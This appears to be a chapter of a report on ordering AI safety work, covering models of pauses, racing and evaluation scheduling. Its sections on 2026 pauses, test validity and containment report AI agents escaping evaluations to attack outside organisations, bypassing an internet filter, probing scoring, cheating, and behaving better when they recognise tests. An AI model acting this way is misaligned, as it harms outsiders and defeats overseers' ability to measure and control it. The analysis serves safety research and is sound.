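
### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. *Differential technological development* quotes a conjecture from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. Even if that is true, the order in which those capabilities arrive can matter. A vaccine that is ready a year before someone releases an engineered virus could save millions of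 people who would die if it came a year later.

In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development*. A protective technology may make another technology less dangerous or serve as a safer replacement for it, as low-emission energy does for coal. The advice works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible and consider AI a promising case.

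Prediction is hard in AI because safety research, like the tools for automating it, can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial products. Whether a project should come first therefore depends on how much protection it adds and how much sooner it brings dangerous systems, not on whether it is called "safety research".

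### What is a month's pause worth?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In the model, a leading developer working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. Its computing power doubles every six months. It uses half of that power to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

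The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control, and the danger has two sources. State hazard is the danger of each month spent with a given AI system. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger system, whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that moves at half the speed takes the same steps, so its total step hazard doesn't change, but it is exposed to each system's state hazard for twice as long. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

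Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to learn something. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, *S*, that keeps protecting people from every later system:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*).

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live longer with each dangerous system.

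For a short pause, after which the developer continues exactly as it would have done, the value of a month is

*mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still for a month. The scenario starts with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Since a total hazard of *A* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*A*), *A* is 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share adds 0.0861 to the stock, which removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The first system is nearly harmless, with a hazard of 0.0024 a month. The opening month of a pause is therefore worth

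0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117.

The benefit of the pause is about 50 times the harm because almost all of the danger lies ahead. Three-quarters of it comes in the last three months of the 18-month period, when AI is improving fastest. A month's pause helps less the later it starts, and from month 15.9 it does more harm than good. By then the current system is dangerous, and little of the danger is still ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

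A 12-month pause lowers the hazard by less than 12 times as much as its first month does, because each month's learning leaves less danger for the next month's to remove. At the usual rate of safety research, the pause lowers the total hazard by 0.875, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan chose the value of *m* to match a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict regulation would have about this effect. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research is that productive, but provides no evidence that it is.

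Gan leaves out the possibility that safety research speeds up capabilities, but the same figures can account for it. Suppose a new safety technique removes 5 per cent of all later hazard but also brings every later system forward. Each month lost at the start would have removed about 8 per cent of that hazard. The technique therefore does more harm than good if it brings later systems forward by more than about 18 days.

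### When is learning first best?

A developer can learn faster during a pause by moving computing power from capability research to safety research. In Gan's scenario, this gives safety research 11 times as much computing power but only about doubles the rate of learning, because returns diminish and some learning needs no extra computing power. Such a pause, lasting 12 months from the start of the scenario, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and starting later does no better.

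That result assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its early findings apply fully to later systems. The table shows how the best time for the pause changes when either assumption fails.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Cut in risk from starting at once | Cut in risk from the best start |
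|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last case. By month 9.2, AI has advanced less than a fifth of the way from the first system to the last. Safety research is already about 22 per cent more productive, and 57 rather than 50 per cent of what people learn will still apply at the end. Together these give about 39 per cent more protection against the final system. The developer still has to pause well before the most dangerous months.

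Pausing too early is also a smaller mistake in this scenario than pausing too late. Pausing at once when it would have been best to wait until month 9.2 leaves the risk at 30 per cent instead of 27. Gan's formulas imply that waiting until month 9.2 when it would have been best to pause at once leaves it at about 24 per cent instead of 15. Someone who doesn't know which case holds should lean towards pausing early.

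All of these figures, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the 40 per cent, depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. Gan notes that other forecasters give much lower risks, such as 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent and everything else in the scenario stayed the same, the best starting date would not change, but a year's pause could reduce the risk by at most 10 percentage points instead of 60. The case for the pause would then depend much more on what people lose by waiting.

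### Limits on risk and delay

The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring developers to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Independent assessors would use the safety case to estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap that risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. If step hazard is real, assessors need the safety case before a developer trains a stronger system, because some of the danger comes before release.

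Such a cap may conflict with a limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay, which limits development to 30 months, and sets a cap of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the combined cap, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to meet the cap. If the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months, but no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

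A developer could spend the first 12 months on safety research alone, then carry out the same development it would have done at full speed. Because its computing power would have quadrupled by then, capability research would need only an eighth of it at each stage instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety research alone is enough, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1 per cent.

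A regulator could therefore gain a lot by learning how productive safety research is before setting the rules. If evidence ruled out the lowest values for that productivity, the regulator would know that it could keep both promises, or keep them while giving up less. Researchers could begin by measuring how much a year of their work reduces particular failures and how well their methods carry over to the next model, although nobody has yet measured the effect on the chance of catastrophe.

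A monthly cap can also allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's combined cap for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 per cent. A cap on the total risk over the whole period would limit this directly.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Gan reports the loss to customers separately and never weighs it against the risk. Bostrom does weigh delay against risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them more years on average whenever

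(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

When waiting is possible, the best delay depends on how fast safety improves. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if launch happens today, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research lowers it. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best delay in years is

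(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, people die while waiting for little improvement, and if it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough.

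Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months after that, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can also test the system during the pause, developers should launch sooner if it passes repeatedly and keep working if it fails.

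An early pause usually does better in Gan's scenario and a late one in Bostrom's, largely because they assume different levels of danger from keeping a powerful system while people study it. In Bostrom's main model, the danger during the pause is ordinary death, at about 2.5 per cent a year. He also tries doubling that rate, in case AI makes the world more dangerous before full deployment. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final system's state hazard is about 0.6 a month, or a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe in one month if nothing improves. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can contain the system reliably. They would have to develop the containment and test it on weaker systems before they built the powerful one.

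Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The main criticism is that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the future generations that human extinction would prevent. Many people alive today also care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, so even a calculation limited to their interests could come out differently. Bostrom acknowledges that the risk in his model could equally be the expected share of the population that dies. The first calculation would then justify a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years, which few people would accept.

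A small change shows how much this matters. Suppose humanity's survival is worth *F* extra years of life for each person now alive, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below

1,360/(1,400 + *F*).

The limit falls from 97 to 49 per cent if *F* is 1,400, to about 9 per cent if *F* is 14,000, and to about 1 per cent if *F* is 140,000. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for someone who gives future generations full weight. He set that view aside in the new paper and warned readers not to fixate on the numbers, because an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. His point about late pauses doesn't depend on whose interests count, since anyone who wants safety should prefer to pause when a month of research achieves most.

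### The racing objection

A developer may agree that a pause would lower the risk but still refuse because a rival would carry on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger possible catastrophe would not change this. In his model, two rivals compete to deploy a very powerful AI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value *V*, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise each of them suffers a loss of *D*. The payoffs are

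leader = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Leading is better for the rival whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 80 per cent and *D* is 1,000. Each rival would rather lead than follow once *V* is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* is above 262.5, and for the two rivals combined only when *V* is above 512.5. Between 12.5 and 262.5, each rival races to deploy a system that it expects to bring it more harm than good. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* doubles, the region's upper limit rises to 512.5 while its lower limit stays at 12.5.

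Good intentions can make matters worse. If a developer believes that its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it would deploy first to stop the rival from deploying, even if its own system were worth nothing.

But the comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. With the same figures and a *V* of 100, leading is worth −130, following is worth −200, and both sides get 0 if neither deploys. If *q* is the chance that the rival will deploy anyway, waiting is worth −200*q*, which is better than deploying when *q* is below 65 per cent. If *D* doubles, that threshold rises to 82.5 per cent. The prospect of a larger catastrophe can therefore deter a developer that thinks its rival might also wait.

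Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that supports this reply. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that this model applies before the race starts, while in his own, the players already assume that the rival will go ahead. Whether restraint is possible therefore depends heavily on what rivals believe about each other, and inspections could change those beliefs. Tan expects monitoring of computing power and independent audits to make the race less intense while both sides are far from deployment. Near the end, though, a side that saw it was about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

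Governments could also change the payoffs. Tan suggests that developers should have to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make the leader wait until deployment is good for both sides, and nobody could afford that if *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help. In the example, a deposit of 100 raises the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 37.5. Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 49 per cent in this example. Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with inspections, to reduce the temptation to sprint at the end.

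A developer with a lead can also pause without anyone's agreement. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months. Competition therefore limits how long one developer can safely pause alone but doesn't rule out a short pause.

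### What developers did in 2026

Several developers paused some of their work in 2026, mostly after incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

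OpenAI stopped again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted that run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

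There is little public information about what developers learned from these pauses. A new failure came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the August pause had not solved the problem. But OpenAI noticed the failure and stopped the run, which may mean that its monitoring had improved. These events don't show whether the pause helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. They also don't show how much a longer pause would achieve. To find out, developers could give the same model the same tests before and after a pause, and record how much effort went into safety in between.

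Also in September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarises it, he argued that slower progress in capabilities could give safety research and testing a year or two, and that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The other two proposals need rivals to act together, which is much harder if each expects the others to keep going.

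Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think these proposals don't go far enough. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom criticises their position and argues that even a limited pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances much faster once the pause ends.

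Others reject a general slowdown. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Leaving the decision to each company may work for a fault that one company can find and fix in a few weeks. But if the necessary research takes longer than the company's lead over its rivals, the company would have to stay paused while they overtook it, or persuade them to pause too.

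## Which AI evaluations should be built and run first?

A developer that pauses for a month cannot run every test it would like, and some of the tests it needs may not exist yet. Evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do) therefore need an order, like other research. As with the study of the valley, an evaluation has value only if some possible result would change a decision that is still open. Its place in the order depends on which decision it informs, when that decision is due, how long the evaluation takes to produce a usable result, and how often it misses a real danger.

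A team can identify the decision by writing down in advance what the developer would do after each possible result and what it would do without any evaluation. A free test that found only half the dangers would be useless to the firm in the earlier example, which would otherwise keep its technology in the laboratory. But it would be worth 25 to a firm that would otherwise release the technology untested, because releasing only after a clean result raises the expected outcome from −31 to −6. AI companies usually intend to release what they build, so even a mediocre evaluation can prevent harm, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

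The decision that an evaluation should inform often comes well before launch. If a system could do harm inside the company, the important decision is whether to train it or let staff use it, and an evaluation that finishes the week before public release may be months late. Lead time is also easy to underestimate, because it includes building the test, getting access to the model, recruiting any participants and analysing the results.

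The highest acceptable miss rate depends on how dangerous the system is likely to be. Let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous, *G* the gain if it is safe, *L* the loss if it is dangerous, and *m* the share of real dangers that the test misses. If the test gives no false alarms, releasing after a clean result is worthwhile only if

*m* < (1 − *p*)*G* / (*pL*).

With the firm's figures (a 5 per cent chance of danger, a gain of 20 and a loss of 1,000), the test can miss up to 38 per cent of dangers. If a stronger system has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the limit falls to 8 per cent. A test good enough for one generation of AI may therefore be too weak for the next, even if it works as well as before.

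### Scheduling by decision date

Suppose a team has to run two evaluations, one after the other. A biology trial takes 9 months and informs a decision at month 12. A cyber test, which measures how well a model can break into computers, takes 3 months and informs a decision at month 4.

| Order | Cyber result, needed by month 4 | Biology result, needed by month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber first | Month 3 | Month 12 |
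| Biology first | Month 12, eight months late | Month 9 |

Either order takes a year, but only the first delivers both results in time. In general, the team should start with the evaluation whose decision comes earliest, however long that evaluation takes. Operations researchers call this the earliest-due-date rule.

The proof swaps neighbours, like the proof for checks that can stop a project. Suppose two neighbouring evaluations start at time *t*, take *a* and *b* months, and inform decisions due at *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ, with *d*ₐ the earlier. If the team runs the less urgent one first, the more urgent one is late by *t* + *a* + *b* − *d*ₐ. After a swap, the more urgent one finishes sooner, and the other is late by *t* + *a* + *b* − *d*ᵦ, which is less. Repeated swaps therefore turn any order into the earliest-decision-first order without increasing the longest delay, so if any order meets every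 date, that one does.

The latest safe starting date is the decision date minus the lead time. On its own, the cyber test could start as late as month 1. But the same team has to start the biology trial by month 3 and finish the cyber test first, so the cyber test has to start immediately. A team with several evaluations should therefore work backwards from the last decision. It should also leave a margin, because if the cyber test overran by a month, its result would still arrive in time but the biology result would be a month late.

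When there isn't time for every evaluation, the team has to choose which to drop. Suppose it also wants to run two short tests of 2 months each, for decisions at months 6 and 8. Dropping the biology trial would let it deliver three results on time, while keeping the trial would leave time for only one other evaluation, the cyber test. The team should compare what the results are worth, because counting finished reports would favor dropping the trial even if it were the only evaluation that dealt with an unrecoverable loss.

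The rule also assumes that an evaluation occupies the team from start to finish. Suppose the biology trial takes one month to set up, six months in an outside laboratory and two months to analyse. The team can set up the trial first, run the cyber test from month 1 to month 4 while the laboratory runs the trial, and finish the biology analysis at month 9. The biology result is then three months early, and the cyber result is still on time but now has no margin for delay.

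If the date of a decision is uncertain, it may be worth running a quick, less accurate version of the test first. Suppose the cyber decision is equally likely to come at any time between months 2 and 6. The full test finds 90 per cent of dangers, and a one-month version finds 60 per cent. The full test alone has a 75 per cent chance of finishing in time, so it would find a danger before the decision 67.5 per cent of the time. Running the quick version first raises this to 75 per cent, if the full test catches everything the quick one does. Adding the quick version would delay the biology trial by a month, so the team would have to start part of the trial work earlier or find another team.

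### What a long lead time costs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

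The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the sessions began on 26 June 2025, not counting the time spent designing the study and recruiting people. OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through, so participants had it for only about the last dozen of the 39 sessions. Two days after the paper's date, METR added two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, to its public chart of AI capabilities. Anyone deciding what to do about those models could not learn from the trial how much they would help a beginner.

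The trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to finish. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought such an effect was as likely as no effect should lower their estimate only from 50 to about 40 per cent after a negative result.

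Other measures were more informative. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

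Some of the trial's findings will stay useful longer than its result for any one model. Models that had outperformed experts on written biology questions gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Researchers can use this comparison to interpret the quick written tests that developers run on each new model, although a later model might help beginners as much as its written scores suggest. They can also shorten the next trial by keeping the laboratory, ethical approval and scoring rules ready, and by measuring intermediate steps from the start.

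### Building harder tests before anyone needs them

An existing evaluation can be quick to run. METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the testers also have to set up access, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. METR still lacked the capacity to measure every important model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon yet.

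Building the tasks takes much longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks had been enough to measure the most capable models for less than four months.

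The estimates were uncertain even below that limit, because it is unclear how long people take to complete long tasks. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

A simple calculation shows when work on harder tests should begin. If the horizon doubles every *D* months and a new suite takes *B* months to build, builders must start by the time the horizon reaches

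current ceiling / 2^(*B*/*D*).

If a test suite can measure time horizons up to 16 hours, horizons double every four months, and a replacement takes a year to build, evaluators have to start building it when the best model's horizon is only 2 hours. METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a one-year project that started then would already have been late, even though the existing suite would still have looked adequate.

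METR saw the need for tools that could measure dangerous capabilities as they advanced, and planned them in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results from METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. It appeared on 20 November 2026, more than six months after the warning about the 16-hour limit.

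AI may eventually shorten the building stage, but it had not done so by then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Test builders who expect AI to take over their work soon may be right, but they would need to be sure of it while there is still time to build new tests before the current ones stop working.

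Adding more tasks of the same kind will not answer every question. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Decisions about robots or biology need their own tests, which a team has to start building separately.

### When the tests themselves may be wrong

Researchers often have to study whether a test measures what people think it measures before the test itself is done. One such study can affect the value of many evaluations, just as checking a shared assumption early made all five projects in the earlier example more valuable.

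Suppose five evaluations each miss a danger 10 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. The chance that all five miss the danger is then about 30 per cent, and adding a sixth test of the same kind would hardly change it. A single test would miss the danger 37 per cent of the time. Cutting its ordinary error rate from 10 to 5 per cent would lower this to 33.5 per cent, while research that cut the chance of recognition from 30 to 10 per cent would lower it to 19 per cent.

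Some evidence supports this worry. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. Five months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

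A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most in tests of what it tends to do. In tests of what it can do, recognition hides a danger only if the model deliberately underperforms. METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that this was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that its measurements were not misleading. These checks are useful only while the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the developer answers truthfully.

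Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 per cent of participants with access to language models never uploaded an image to them. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which may mean that four hours of training had not taught them to ask good questions. METR tries to avoid this problem by using a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that runs the model and correct needless failures before the full evaluation.

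Tests can overstate abilities as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Months earlier, the best models had passed 50 per cent on much longer tasks in METR's suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most research lacks, so he is probably right that the gap is large. But OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23 per cent in March, so its data don't justify delaying tests of what AI research agents might do next.

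The scale of the measure also needs checking before anyone uses it to plan. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A team that predicted the date of the next ceiling from the first increase would expect it too early.

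Developers can measure a test's miss rate by planting dangers for it to find. They could give some models a hidden ability or a bad habit, mix them with ordinary models, and ask testers who do not know which is which to find them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the test misses fewer than 38 per cent of dangers, the testers would have to find seven out of seven. To show that it misses fewer than 8 per cent, the limit for the more dangerous system, they would have to find 36 out of 36. Planted dangers may be easier to find than natural ones, so the miss rate for natural dangers could be higher even after a perfect score.

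### Containment before capability

An evaluation of whether a system can attack computers may itself lead to an attack, as evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models did in 2026. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. METR investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

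Developers therefore have to test the containment before the capability, because a dangerous check should come after any safe check that might give a reason not to run it. Engineers can look for unintended connections to the outside world without running a powerful model, and if they find one, they lose little by postponing the evaluation. They should repeat this check whenever they change the test environment. They should also start with weaker models, though a barrier that holds a weak model may not hold a strong one.

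The schedule must also include time for the containment check. If the check adds a month to the cyber test in the earlier example, the cyber result arrives at month 4, just in time, but the biology result is delayed until month 13. When the schedule has no room for the check, the developer should postpone the decision or make it without the cyber result, assuming that the system may be dangerous. Skipping the check would save a month but expose outsiders to the danger the test is meant to measure.

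### When should protection come before measurement?

Evaluations take time and staff away from mitigations, which are measures that lower a danger, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Sometimes it is better to put mitigations in place first.

Testing first wastes time if the developer should add the safeguard whatever the result. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and would prevent 90 per cent of a loss of 1,000, so that it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.2 per cent. A clean result from the firm's test, which misses one danger in five, lowers that chance from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the developer should still add the safeguard. If the safeguard costs 20, it is worthwhile only above about 2.2 per cent, and a clean result would justify leaving it out. In that case, for a developer that will release the system either way, testing first reduces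 the average total cost to about 15, from 25 if it always adds the safeguard.

Several AI companies faced this choice in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons, and that the companies released the models with extra safeguards. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would have taken most of a year, and its result would not have ruled out the danger either. Adding the safeguards first was sensible unless they were very expensive or blocked much legitimate research.

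Protecting first can also mean guarding against the wrong danger. Suppose a system will cause harm of 100, spread evenly over a year, from one of two sources that seem equally likely, and the developer can block only one. If it guesses, the average harm is 50. If it first spends a month on a test that identifies the actual source four times in five, the average harm is about 27, including the harm during that month. Testing first is better than guessing as long as the test takes less than four and a half months. If the developer can switch safeguards easily, it does better by blocking one source at once, running the test, and switching if the test identifies the other source. With a six-month test, the average harm is then 35, compared with 60 for waiting and 50 for guessing without testing.

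The accidents of 2026 show why it matters what a safeguard is aimed at. They happened during evaluations, where filters on what the public can ask a released model would have given no protection.

Bengio and colleagues say that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is less severe for measures that governments can easily remove. They can introduce such a measure now, start the slow evaluation at the same time, and schedule a review for when the result is due. If a measure would be hard to reverse, the evaluation should come first, unless the danger could cause an unrecoverable loss before the result arrives.

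Evidence about how far AI is speeding up its own development has arrived this slowly. METR examined the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones).

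Rougher estimates were available sooner. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone whose decision depended on whether the speed-up was substantial could have used that figure, allowing for the fact that it came from the company itself. METR's slower study added an outside judgement and data on unreleased models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work. A government that needs to check such evidence before a decision would have to negotiate access before the study begins and include the negotiation in the lead time.

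## Do published AI safety priorities say what to do first?

Nobody schedules AI safety research as a whole, although a developer can schedule its own evaluations. Governments, companies and research groups publish lists of the work they consider most important. A funder choosing one more project would want to know what to start now, what can wait, and what new evidence would justify changing the plan. Most published lists cover only part of this.

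### The 2025 expert survey

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues sorted 105 areas of technical research into 20 categories and asked experts to rate the areas they knew something about. They invited 515 people, mainly people who had written papers on those areas, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who answered worked at universities, and most of the others worked at companies or non-profits. The survey produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

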